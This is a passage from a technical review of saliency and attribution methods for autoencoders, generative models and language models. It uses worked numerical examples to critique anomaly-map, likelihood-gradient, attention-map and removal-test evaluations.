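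On MVTec-AD, the plain error map beat the gradient of the whole loss in 11 of the 15 categories. The KL gradient was worse than chance for hazelnuts, pills and screws. One possible reason is that a scratch on a screw, which changes the image much less than a large tumour does, is too small to move the representation far from the centre of the distribution and might even move it closer.

High AUROCs also overstate how well the maps outline tumours. Zimmerer and colleagues measured this with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their areas. Their method scored 0.36 with default settings and 0.44 after tuning on labelled scans, compared with 0.42 for the error map of an earlier VAE. Two methods without deep learning, one of them based on the symmetry of the brain, scored 0.72 and 0.75. The scores come from different editions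 of the dataset, but the gap is large. Zimmerer and colleagues reasonably argue that these two methods rely on knowledge about brains and wouldn't transfer to other organs.

### Following the gradient to a normal image

Dehaene and colleagues argue that a single gradient isn't enough, and that one should follow it from the image all the way to the nearest normal image. Their method starts at the input x₀ and repeatedly changes the pixels to reduce

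E(x) = L_r(x) + λ × Σ_i |x_i − x₀,i|

where L_r is the reconstruction term of the loss. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the input, and it favours changing a few pixels over changing many. The map is the difference between the input and the final image.

In the example with equal pixels, the input (3, 1, 1) could become normal by lowering the first pixel by 2 or by raising the other two by 2 each. The penalty for lowering the first is half as large, so with a small λ the method ends very close to (1, 1, 1), and the map is about (2, 0, 0). This map marks only the defect, whereas the error map missed it and the single gradient marked all three pixels.

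The method also did best in all 15 categories of MVTec-AD, with an average AUROC of 0.893, compared with 0.781 for the plain error. A little over half of this gain comes from following the gradient. The rest comes from comparing the input with the final image by structural similarity, which is computed over small patches, instead of by squared differences between pixels, as in the plain error. For the same VAE, an error map based on structural similarity averages 0.829 without the gradient steps.

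On brain scans the benefit nearly disappeared. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.861 with the iterations, 0.856 with the plain error and 0.900 with the single gradient of the reconstruction term. The iterations follow a gradient to the nearest normal image, which only helps if the model has learned what normal images look like. Zhou and colleagues suspect that their VAE had not learned normal brains well enough, since the final images still differed from the input in healthy regions.

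### An error map can already be a likelihood gradient

For one kind of autoencoder, the plain error map approximates the gradient of log p(x), without any backpropagation. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, prove this for denoising autoencoders. If the noise added to the training images is Gaussian with a small variance σ², the best possible reconstruction is

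x̂ ≈ x + σ² ∇log p(x)

The residual x̂ − x, divided by σ², is therefore approximately the gradient of the log-density. The best guess x̂ moves towards higher density because a noisy image is more likely to have come from a region where clean images are common. Diffusion models use the same relation.

For example, suppose the clean values of a single pixel follow a standard normal distribution and the noise variance is 0.01. The best reconstruction of an input x is x/1.01, so an input of 2 becomes about 1.98. The residual is about −0.0198, and dividing it by the noise variance gives −1.98, which approximates the true gradient of the log-density at 2, −2.

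The size of the reconstruction error therefore measures how steep the log-density is, not how improbable an image is. As Alain and Bengio point out, the steepness is zero at a peak but also at the bottom of a valley between two peaks. They trained a denoising autoencoder on points along a spiral and found small errors halfway between two arms, where there were no data. An anomalous image midway between two types of normal image could have a blank error map for the same reason.

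Taking the gradient of the error, as in the first section of the derivation above, would add a second derivative. Alain and Bengio show that J ≈ I + σ²H, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p(x). Substituting this and the formula for x̂ into 2(I − J)ᵀ(x − x̂) gives

∇‖x − x̂‖² ≈ 2σ⁴ H ∇log p(x)

The factor H can change the ranking of the pixels. Take two independent normal pixels with mean 0 and variances 1 and 4, and the input (2, 4), where each pixel is two standard deviations from its mean. The gradient of the log-density is (−2, −1), and multiplying it by H gives (2, 0.25). The first pixel's value was twice as large as the second's in magnitude, and is now eight times as large. For a denoising autoencoder, the plain error map is the better choice for finding which pixel changes would make the image more typical.

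The theorem assumes a very flexible network, plenty of data and small noise. But when the noise is small, training includes no examples far from the data, and Alain and Bengio found that the residuals there could point the wrong way. This is a serious limitation for anomaly maps, because anomalies are often far from the training data. When Zimmerer and colleagues tested a denoising autoencoder on tumours, it scored 0.808, about the same as the VAE's error map (0.817).

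### Models that assign high likelihood to the wrong images

Some generative models compute log p(x) exactly, so a user can differentiate it without relying on a bound or on a denoiser. A flow-based model is an invertible network f that turns an image into a vector of the same size with a simple distribution p_z, usually a standard normal. The log-density of the image is

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

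where the second term corrects for how much f stretches or compresses the space around x. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN instead predicts each pixel from the ones before it and adds up the log-probabilities.

An exact likelihood may still be a poor measure of whether an image looks normal. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a flow-based model, on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured how many bits per pixel value the model needed for new images, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Glow needed 3.46 bits for new CIFAR-10 photographs but only 2.39 for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers not used in training. An image has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. When trained on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), Glow needed 2.96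 bits for new clothing and 1.83 for handwritten digits. VAEs and PixelCNNs showed the same pattern.

It doesn't work in both directions, since a model trained on house numbers did not favour CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the effect partly to the variance of the pixel values in the two datasets. A simple model shows how variance can matter. Suppose it treats all 3,072 values as independent and normally distributed around middle grey, with variance 1. Then

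log p(x) = −½‖x‖² + constant

and a uniform grey rectangle has a higher density than any photograph. The gradient is −x, which points towards grey for every pixel and is largest for the brightest and darkest ones. A likelihood map from this model would mark the high-contrast parts of an ordinary photograph, whether or not anything in them was unusual.

This is a reason to distrust likelihood maps, but the experiments don't show that the maps fail. Nalisnick and colleagues compared whole images from different datasets, whereas a saliency map compares pixels within one image. Even if a model ranks images badly, its gradient could still be larger at a tumour than in the surrounding tissue, as the results on brain scans suggest.

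*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) examines individual pixels in a PixelCNN trained on clothing. Background pixels dominate the likelihood of both clothing and digits, and they are the reason the digits score so highly. The proposed remedy is to train a second model on perturbed copies of the training images, so that it learns mostly about backgrounds, and to use the difference

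log p(x) − log p_background(x)

The background contributes roughly equally to both terms and cancels, so only the object's pixels remain important. With this likelihood ratio as the score, clothing correctly ranks above digits.

However, a pixel's contribution to the likelihood differs from its gradient. In the grey model, a grey pixel contributes more to log p(x) than any other, but its gradient is zero. Background pixels that dominate the likelihood therefore needn't dominate a gradient map. If they do, the ratio may also help, since its gradient is ∇log p(x) − ∇log p_background(x), and whatever the two gradients share cancels. This difference has the form of a contrast between two classes, with the perturbed images as the foil. It needs no labels, but the user has to choose the perturbation. Whatever the perturbation preserves counts as background, so one that scrambles textures and keeps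 colours would tend to remove colour from the map.

### Error maps and gradient maps of a noisy machine

*Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues, 2026) compares error maps with several gradient methods on the same models, using sound recordings of an industrial wood planer. The models take each ten-second recording as a spectrogram, an image with time on one axis and pitch on the other. The training set contains 4,327 recordings of normal operation. The test set contains 3,235 recordings, including 105 with a broken, stuck or uneven board.

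The standard and masked autoencoders have the same architecture but different training tasks. The standard autoencoder reconstructs the whole spectrogram. The masked autoencoder receives a spectrogram with 30% of its area hidden in small patches, and its loss counts only the hidden patches. The network has skip connections, which pass detail from the encoder straight to the decoder, so a standard autoencoder can learn to copy much of its input, including anomalies. Copying doesn't help with a hidden patch, which the network has to predict from its surroundings. At test time, both versions receive the complete spectrogram.

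The masked version was slightly worse at detecting anomalous recordings, with an average AUROC of 0.864 over five training runs, compared with 0.885 for the standard version. The standard deviations were 0.048 and 0.032, so this difference could be due to chance.

To explain the detections, Elrashid and colleagues used the mean squared reconstruction error as the target for five methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and Grad-CAM. They used the plain error map as a sixth method.

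The first test compares the maps with human judgement. Experts marked the anomalous intervals in 46 recordings by listening and inspecting the spectrograms. Elrashid and colleagues added up each map over all pitches, kept the highest peaks, and checked which seconds contained one. The F-score combines the share of anomalous seconds that contain a peak with the share of seconds containing a peak that are anomalous. Masked training raised the score for every method. The plain gradient of the masked autoencoder scored highest, at 0.63. The standard autoencoder's best map, the plain error, scored 0.55.

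The second test asks whether the marked regions account for the model's error:

1. Reconstruct the spectrogram and measure the error.
2. Replace the marked regions of the input by their reconstructions, as an estimate of how they would sound in normal operation.
3. Reconstruct the altered spectrogram and measure the error again.
4. The faithfulness score is 1 minus the new error divided by the old one, or 0 if that is negative.

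If the error falls from 10 to 4, for example, the score is 0.6. Replacing a region with a reconstruction has an advantage over blurring it or blacking it out, since a blurred or black region could itself look anomalous to the model. Masked training also improved this score for all six methods, and the masked autoencoder's error map was the most faithful. Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP were more faithful than plain gradients and SmoothGrad but located the anomalies less precisely, and Grad-CAM did worst overall. Elrashid and colleagues conclude that the masked autoencoder's error map is the most reliable explanation.

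The second test favours error maps by design, though. An error map marks where the input and its reconstruction differ most, and the test removes those differences. In the example with equal pixels, the error map for the input (3, 1, 1) marks the second and third pixels. Replacing them with their reconstructions gives (3, 3, 3), which the autoencoder reproduces perfectly, so the faithfulness score is 1. The gradient is largest at the first pixel, where the defect is. That pixel's reconstruction is also 3, so replacing it changes nothing and gives a score of 0.

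One version of the test replaces whole seconds of sound, but only those that the experts had marked as anomalous, so it also fails to penalize a map for peaks elsewhere. The F-score counts such peaks as errors and involves no reconstructions, so it compares error maps and gradients more fairly. A gradient map had the highest F-score, although with 46 recordings a difference of a few hundredths between methods means little.

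## What can be differentiated in GANs, diffusion models and language models?

Every target so far has been a function of an input image, so the map could colour that image's pixels. Many generative models take no image as input. A generative adversarial network (GAN) starts from random numbers, a text-to-image model from random numbers and a prompt, and a language model from text. All of them are differentiable, but the method used for classifiers fails at a different step in each.

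### GANs have no input pixels

A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a vector of random noise z into an image. The discriminator receives real and generated images and scores how real each one looks. The rows of the generator's Jacobian J correspond to output pixels and the columns to noise values.

Suppose a generator turns two noise values into three pixels, (2z₁, z₁ + z₂, z₂). Its Jacobian has the rows (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). To explain the left side of the picture, a user could take the sum of the first two pixels as the target. The gradient is then (3, 1), so changing the first noise value affects the target three times as much as changing the second by the same amount. But noise values have no position in the picture, so this gradient can't be drawn over it as a saliency map.

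The columns of J are more useful here. The first column, (2, 1, 0), has one entry per output pixel and shows where the picture changes when z₁ rises. A user can approximate it without backpropagation by generating two pictures with slightly different values of z₁ and subtracting them. However, z₁ doesn't correspond to a named feature. If the noise is normally distributed, its axes are as arbitrary as those of a VAE that allows correlated noise.

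Brocki and Chung suggest their concept score for VAEs "and related generative models", but the score needs an encoder, which a standard GAN lacks. One can still compute a concept vector d for smiling from the noise vectors of generated faces. The product Jd then shows which output pixels change as the noise vector moves along d.

To study a real photograph, one first has to find a noise vector that reproduces it. *Your Local GAN* (2019) does this by gradient descent, and uses a saliency map along the way. *Your Local GAN* (2019) passes the photograph x through the discriminator, which has an attention layer, and averages the attention that each location receives from all the others. This average, resized to S′, weights the error that the search minimises:

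‖(D⁰(G(z)) − D⁰(x)) · S′‖²

where D⁰ is the part of the discriminator before the attention layer. The search therefore tolerates errors wherever the discriminator pays little attention. Any map drawn from the recovered vector describes the reproduction G(z), which may differ from the photograph in those places.

The discriminator takes an image and outputs a score with a clear meaning, so the classifier method works on it unchanged. *xAI-GAN* (2020) computes saliency maps for the discriminator during training and compares them with the gradient that the discriminator passes back to the generator. The two are similar, but the saliency map keeps only the largest magnitude across the colour channels, whereas the generator gets a separate signed value for each channel. If a generated face has three eyes, the map may mark the third eye as the reason the discriminator rejects the picture, but it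 doesn't show why the generator produced it.

### Which word affected which pixels?

A text-to-image diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion takes a prompt, which is an input that people understand. The model encodes each word of the prompt as a vector, starts from random noise, and uses the word vectors to remove the noise over many steps. A decoder turns the result into a picture. It is then natural to ask which parts of the picture a given word affected, so the map has to colour the output.

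Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, rejected gradients for this purpose because computing them would require a backward pass for every pixel through all the denoising steps. They also found masking methods unattractive because minor changes to the input produced very different images in their pilot experiments.

The first objection applies only to backpropagation, which computes rows of the Jacobian. A word's map is a combination of columns, which forward-mode differentiation can compute in one pass through the steps by carrying derivatives from input to output. The user would have to choose a direction in which to change the word's vector, such as from "monkey" towards "animal". The second objection is harder to answer, because if a small change rearranges the whole picture, a derivative may be a poor guide to what would happen without the word.

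Tang and colleagues instead read the map from the model's cross-attention layers. At each location of a coarse grid, such a layer computes a weight for every word, and the weights add up to 1. The layer then adds up the words' value vectors in these proportions. DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps) has three steps:

1. Collect the weights for one word from every attention head, layer and denoising step.
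2. Enlarge each grid of weights to the size of the picture.
3. Add up the grids. To get a sharp outline, keep the pixels above a fixed fraction of the highest value.

They tested the outlines on 100 pictures generated from the captions of real photos. In each picture, they first outlined by hand every object that a noun in the caption referred to. The table gives the average percentage overlap with these hand-drawn outlines for the 80 object classes of the COCO dataset and for all nouns. Mask2Former was trained on outlines of the 80 classes. CLIPSeg was also trained on outlines but accepts any text, and STEGO was trained without outlines.

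| Method | 80 classes | All nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Marking the whole picture | 20.4 | 21.1 |
| STEGO | 35.8 | 53.6 |
| DAAM, keeping pixels above 0.4 of the highest value | 64.8 | 60.7 |
| Mask2Former | 84.0 | 32.5 |
| CLIPSeg | 78.6 | 71.6 |

For other kinds of words, Tang and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how well the map reflected the word. After they removed words that raters found too abstract, such as "the", the average ratings ranged from 3.4 to 4.2, with adverbs and numerals lowest.

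These are good results for a model that was never trained to outline objects, but they measure whether the map locates the object, which CLIPSeg can do without access to the diffusion model. Another experiment gives better evidence that the maps follow a word's influence. Maps for adjectives spread far beyond the nouns that the adjectives describe. When Tang and colleagues changed only the adjective and kept the layout fixed, the entire picture changed, as the broad maps would suggest.

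Attention maps mainly omit what the layer does with a word after attending to it. Suppose that at one location "monkey" has a weight of 0.7 and a value vector of length 1, while "walking" has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 10. After weighting, "walking" contributes a vector of length 1 and "monkey" one of length 0.7, although the attention map shows a higher value for "monkey". The text encoder also mixes information between words before denoising starts, so the vector for "hat" may contain information about the monkey wearing it.

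Attention is still the usual basis for these maps. *DreamReader* (2026), a toolkit for studying text-to-image models, lists cross-attention as the way to link words to pixels. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) separates the maps by denoising step, so a user can see when two words compete for the same area. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) criticises DAAM for treating all attention heads equally. It selects heads by how strongly they respond to words for a visual concept, such as colour. The user therefore has to choose a list of concepts, which DAAM doesn't require.

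Gradients have made more progress in diffusion models that write text. Such a model starts from a fully masked sequence and fills in words over many steps. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies a version of Integrated Gradients at each step t. The target F_t measures how committed the model is to its own completion, and the baseline is the same partly filled sequence X_t with the prompt C masked. The values of all the words add up to

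F_t(X_t, C) − F_t(X_t, ∅)

A positive value means that a word pushes the model towards its completion, and a negative value that it holds the model back.

Because X_t is the same in both terms, this difference leaves out the prompt's effect on earlier steps. If a model answering a question about the capital of France has already written "on the Seine", it may predict "Paris" even with the question masked. "France" then gets a low score at this step, although it led the model to write "Seine".

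### Language models come with a list of classes

An ordinary language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens before it. It computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary and turns the logits into probabilities with a softmax, as a classifier does. The correct answer during training is the token that comes next in the text, so nobody has to label anything.

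The gradient recipe therefore works with only one change. Each token enters the model as a vector, so its gradient is also a vector, which the user has to reduce to one number. Common choices are to sum the absolute values of the gradient's entries or to take the gradient's dot product with the token's vector ("gradient × input").

For language models that also accept images, we can again compute a saliency map over pixels. *Generalizing from SIMPLE to HARD Visual Reasoning* (2025) differentiates the loss on the tokens of a written chain of reasoning with respect to each pixel, multiplies the gradient by the pixel value, and marks the top 1% of pixels. As in Rectified Gradient, this multiplication gives any pixel with the value 0 a score of 0.

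Choosing the target is again the hard part, since the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of candidates. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses the input "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". The map for the logit of "barking" usually highlights the last word, "from". This is correct, since "from" calls for a word ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model preferred "barking" to other such words.

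They therefore differentiate the logit of the chosen token minus the logit of an alternative token, called the foil. With "crying" as the foil, the map highlights "dog", because dogs bark more often than they cry. With "walking" as the foil, it highlights "stop", because people more often want to stop a dog from barking than from walking.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose "stop", "dog" and "from" affect the logits of the three candidates as shown in the first three rows of the table, and don't affect the logits of the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose also that the model gives "barking" a probability of 0.6, "walking" 0.3 and "crying" 0.1.

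| Target | stop | dog | from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "barking" | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Logit of "crying" | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Logit of "walking" | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| "barking" against "crying" | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| "barking" against "walking" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-probability of "barking" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

The influence of "from" is the largest in every logit and cancels in every comparison.

Yin and Neubig tested whether such maps help people predict the model's output. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw an input, two possible next tokens and, in most cases, a map, and guessed which token GPT-2 gave the higher probability. They gave 4,000 answers, 800 per condition.

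| Map shown | Correct guesses | Maps rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38% | – |
| Gradient × input, one token | 64.00% | 62.12% |
| Gradient × input, token against foil | 65.62% | 63.88% |
| Erasing words, one token | 63.12% | 46.50% |
| Erasing words, token against foil | 64.62% | 64.88% |

Yin and Neubig report that both gains in accuracy from adding a foil are statistically significant in a model that allows for differences between students and word pairs. However, the gains are 13 and 12 more correct answers out of 800. A simple comparison of two such percentages has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so I would not rely on a gain of about 1.5 points without a replication. The maps also helped little when GPT-2 was wrong. Accuracy was then 48.25% with no map and 52.25% with either contrastive map, both close to chance.

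The user must also choose a foil, but many foils produce similar maps. Yin and Neubig computed maps for common target words, using each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens as a foil, and grouped the foils by the similarity of their maps. For the target "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "herself" and similar words. A user who wants to know why the model chose a male pronoun may therefore get much the same map with any of these foils.

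### Whole answers

People usually want an explanation of a whole answer, which a language model writes one token at a time. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, illustrates the consequences with the prompt "Translate to French: 'The dog is black.'" and the answer "Le chien est noir." He computes three maps with Integrated Gradients:

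- With the prediction of "noir" as the target and all earlier tokens eligible for credit, most of it goes to "Le chien est", the words the model has just written.
- With the same target and credit only for the prompt, the map concentrates on "black".
- The third map, also restricted to the prompt, has the log-probability of the whole sentence as its target. This is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

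Nguyen warns against reading the first map as evidence that the prompt didn't matter. In his tests on 120 factual questions, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the credit and the question received 25%. If a summary contains an invented fact, such a map could lead a user to blame the model's earlier words and overlook a misleading sentence in the source document.

Restricting credit to the prompt can also miss a word's indirect influence. The model generated "chien" because of "dog", and French uses "noir" rather than "noire" because "chien" is masculine. Since the second map is computed with "Le chien est" held fixed, "dog" may get no credit for the form of the last word.

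Other work from 2026 also uses the probability of a complete answer, for different purposes:

- For multiple-choice questions, *ABLE* (2026) applies gradient × input to the summed log-probability of each option. This gives one map per option, and the maps together serve as a fingerprint for comparing language models.
- *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores each prompt token by how much it raises the probability of the response. This requires the probability of the response when the token is unknown, which a language model doesn't output directly because it predicts each token from all the tokens before it.
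- *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) measures how far the log-probability of an answer falls when the picture, the text or both are masked, and divides the total between them by the Shapley value. If masking the picture costs 4, masking the text costs 1 and masking both costs 7, the picture gets ½(4 + 7 − 1) = 5 and the text gets 2.

### Target logits in attribution graphs

An attribution graph extends a saliency map to the steps inside the model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace part of a language model with sparse features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, and trace how each feature influences later features and the output logits. They keep the attention patterns fixed, which makes the direct effects between features linear.

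The graph can contain several target logits. To decide which features to show, Ameisen and colleagues add up each feature's influence on the logits, weighting each logit by its probability. Crabbé and van der Schaar use a similar probability-weighted mix, in which the gradients of two equally likely classes cancel. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this cancellation by first taking the absolute value of every connection, which requires a separate backward pass for each node.

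*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), the open-source version of the method, targets by default the ten most likely tokens or the smallest set that covers 95% of the probability, whichever is smaller. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.96, that token is the only target and the graph has no output node for any other token. Users can instead choose a difference between two logits, as Yin and Neubig do, or any other function of the logits.

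In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) use a centred logit, which is the target token's logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary. They subtract the average because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, and they say the centred logit measures how much a component raises the token's probability.

This is only roughly true. The log-probability subtracts an average weighted by probability, which a few plausible tokens dominate, whereas centring subtracts an average over the whole vocabulary, which consists almost entirely of tokens the model would never choose. Centring therefore removes influence common to all tokens but not influence shared only by the plausible ones. In the "barking" example, "from" has no influence on most of the vocabulary, so its value stays close to 5 after centring, while the log-probability map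 gives it 0.

Even with a well-chosen target, a method can't show influence that it excludes. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" had hardly any influence in the graph, and they suspect that it acts mainly through the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) adds an explanation of these patterns to the graph.

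### Labels or known meanings?

Whether a user can choose a target directly depends on whether they know what an output means, not on whether people labelled the training data. Language models need no human labels, but the method used for classifiers works on them because each logit corresponds to a token the user can read. It also works on a GAN's discriminator, whose output indicates whether an image is real or generated, and the training program supplies those labels automatically. Supervised contrastive encoders learn from class labels, but they output a vector whose components have no names, so the user can't choose a target directly.

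## How can a saliency map be tested when there is no correct class?

The usual way to test a classifier's saliency map is to remove the pixels it marks and measure how the class probability changes. This test has two versions, deletion and insertion, which Lin and colleagues adapt to encoders. Deletion starts from the complete image and blurs its pixels, highest-ranked first. If the map is good, the probability falls steeply and the area under its curve is small. Insertion starts from a blurred copy and restores the pixels in the same order, so a good map gives a large area. If the probability of "dog" falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when the top-ranked tenth of the pixels is blurred, but only to 0.8 when a random tenth is, the map has found pixels that the classifier relies on for this answer.

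An encoder has no class probability to measure, so the user must choose a target to compute the saliency map and then needs another number to evaluate it.

### How far does the representation move?

Crabbé and van der Schaar measure the movement of the representation itself. They replace the top-ranked pixels of an image x with those of a baseline image x̄ and compute

shift = ‖f(x) − f(m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ x̄)‖

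where the mask m is 0 at the replaced pixels and 1 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. In the three-pixel autoencoder, whose representation is (x₁, x₂), take the input (3, 1, 5) and a black baseline. Blackening the first pixel moves the representation by 3, blackening the second moves it by 1, and blackening the third doesn't move it. This agrees with the self-similarity map, (3, 1, 0).

They ran the test on a denoising autoencoder for handwritten digits (MNIST), an autoencoder for heartbeat recordings (ECG5000), where the features are time steps instead of pixels, and a SimCLR encoder for the small photographs of CIFAR-10. With self-similarity maps, the shift grew quickly over the first few features and more slowly afterwards, and it was much larger than when they masked features at random. Integrated Gradients did best on all three encoders.

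Part of its lead may come from the design of the test. The squared shift contains the self-similarity target, f(x) · f(x′), where x′ is the masked image:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² = ‖f(x)‖² − 2 f(x) · f(x′) + ‖f(x′)‖²

For a linear encoder and a black baseline, the Integrated Gradients value for each pixel is exactly how much the target falls when that pixel turns black. In the example, turning the first pixel black lowers the target from 10 to 1, turning the second black lowers it from 10 to 9, and the map is (9, 1, 0). A plain gradient estimates the effect of a small change, which this test doesn't measure.

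Random masking is also easy to beat on handwritten digits. Most of each image is already black, so with a black baseline, masking a random pixel usually changes nothing. Ranking the pixels by brightness would probably beat random masking too, without using the encoder, so it would be a more demanding comparison.

The shift also depends on the scale of the latent units. If the second unit is multiplied by 10, blackening the second pixel moves the representation by 10 instead of 1, so that pixel appears more important than the first. Measuring how far the reconstruction moves avoids this problem for a plain autoencoder.

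### What a second team could reproduce

Pariza, Pal and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiments with the original code in *Reproducibility Study of "Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models"*. They confirmed all the trends for digits and heartbeats but could not reproduce the advantage over random masking on CIFAR-10. Crabbé and van der Schaar suggested that the two studies might have used different SimCLR weights, but Pariza and colleagues did not have the resources to check.

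If the weights are the reason, the maps may work for one training run and not for another, which would matter to a user with only one encoder. The masking could also be the reason. Random masking scatters isolated specks over a photograph, and an encoder may react strongly to them even if the pixels they cover are unimportant. Masking random patches would be a useful second comparison.

The trends did hold for a denoising autoencoder trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, so the method doesn't fail on all photographs. But with Cora, a network of citations between academic papers, Pariza and colleagues isolated the most important papers instead of masking pixels, and both the advantage over random choices and the lead of Integrated Gradients disappeared.

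They also measured shifts for variational autoencoders trained on digits. The table gives averages over five runs for three of these models.

| Share of pixels masked | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC-VAE, β = 1 | 0.58 | 2.84 | 15.96 | 28.35 | 28.35 |
| β-VAE, β = 1 | 0.86 | 5.12 | 24.97 | 40.81 | 40.81 |
| β-VAE, β = 10 | 0.51 | 1.34 | 4.55 | 7.35 | 7.35 |

The shift stops growing by the time 50% of the pixels have been removed, presumably because only black pixels are left. But it doesn't rise fastest at the start. For the TC-VAE, removing the first 5% of the pixels moves the representation by 0.58, and removing the next 5% adds 2.26. The encoder may represent a digit that has lost a few pixels in much the same way as the intact digit, so the effect of removing a pixel depends on which others have already been removed.

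Raw shifts are not comparable between models either. Raising β from 1 to 10 cuts the β-VAE's final shift from 40.81 to 7.35, because a larger β pulls the representations closer together. Masking 20% of the pixels produces a similar share of the final shift in all three models (56%, 61% and 62%).

Pariza and colleagues also confirmed that maps of encoders trained on different tasks correlate only moderately, with all six correlations within 0.02 of the originals. The finding that disentangling a VAE's units doesn't make their maps more distinct held for ordinary VAEs, but not after they added a training penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels of the map. With this penalty, the correlation between different units' maps on MNIST clearly fell as β rose.

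### What replaces the missing pixels?

A masked image can look unlike anything the encoder saw in training, so a large shift may be caused by the mask rather than by the missing information. When Pariza and colleagues made the mask and the replacement values depend on each pixel's original brightness, none of the earlier trends held. In two of the three variants, the shift stayed constant after the first 10% of the pixels were masked.

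They attribute this to gradient saturation, but measuring the shift involves no gradients. Also, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, two of their three formulas still turn a white pixel black and treat only grey pixels differently. The result is therefore surprising and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Møller and colleagues trained two versions of their mask-drawing network, NEM-U, one that blackens the discarded pixels and one that replaces them with noise. For a classifier's representation of VOC photographs, the share of the map inside the object boxes was 0.823 with blackening and 0.503 with noise. For SimCLR, it was 0.710 with blackening and 0.751 with noise. The choice of replacement thus changed the maps considerably, and neither choice was better for both encoders.

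Blurring pixels leaves fewer hard edges than blackening them, but it removes less information because it preserves colours and large shapes. Replacing pixels with an autoencoder's reconstruction looks more natural still, but this favoured error maps in the test on wood-planer recordings. Since every replacement has some drawback, it is safest to repeat a removal test with several replacements and trust only the rankings that stay the same.

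### A map does best on its own target

In the three-pixel autoencoder, the map of unit 1 is (1, 0, 0) and the map of unit 2 is (0, 1, 0). Suppose a test removes each map's top-ranked pixel. The first map scores higher if the test measures the change in unit 1, and the second scores higher if it measures the change in unit 2, although both maps correctly describe their own targets. A removal test can therefore compare several methods for the same target, but using the change in one target to compare maps of different targets is circular.

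COCOA's target is an image's similarity to a corpus of chosen images minus its similarity to a foil. When Lin and colleagues also used that quantity to evaluate the maps, COCOA won every comparison with other targets. They acknowledge that this test favours COCOA, calling the result "perhaps unsurprising". They therefore added a second measure, the class probability from a linear classifier trained on the encoder's representations.

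They applied it to a SimCLR encoder on ImageNet, a SimSiam encoder on CIFAR-10, and a classifier of bone and joint X-rays from the MURA dataset. SimSiam is a self-supervised method that, unlike SimCLR, doesn't train the encoder to give different pictures dissimilar representations. The table gives the results for Integrated Gradients when the image and the corpus belong to the same class.

| Test and target | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | MURA |
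|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better), self-similarity | 0.362 | 0.403 | 0.631 |
| Insertion, COCOA | 0.422 | 0.386 | 0.807 |
| Insertion, random order | 0.269 | 0.329 | 0.624 |
| Deletion (lower is better), self-similarity | 0.136 | 0.249 | 0.513 |
| Deletion, COCOA | 0.119 | 0.230 | 0.330 |
| Deletion, random order | 0.268 | 0.329 | 0.629 |

COCOA does better than self-similarity in five of the six comparisons. The exception is insertion on CIFAR-10, where it does slightly worse and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. COCOA's largest lead is on the X-rays, where self-similarity does no better than a random order at insertion. But the X-rays are also the least relevant case for models without classes, because the encoder was trained on the labels "normal" and "abnormal", and the results were measured with the same network's final layer.

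The classifier only partly removes the circularity. It needs labels, and so does the corpus of 100 training images from a chosen class. COCOA therefore uses class information that self-similarity lacks, and its target is close to a simple classifier. The scores show that COCOA is better at finding pixels that matter for a class, but not that self-similarity maps are worse descriptions of what the encoder represents.

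On CIFAR-10, the insertion score depended far more on the saliency method than on the target. With self-similarity as the target, the score was 0.403 for Integrated Gradients, 0.500 for Gradient SHAP and 0.630 for RISE, the random-mask method. Switching the target to COCOA changed these scores by at most 0.033. RISE's lead may be partly due to the test itself. Because RISE's maps are smooth, the test restores whole regions at a time, which probably gives the encoder a more natural input than scattered pixels do.

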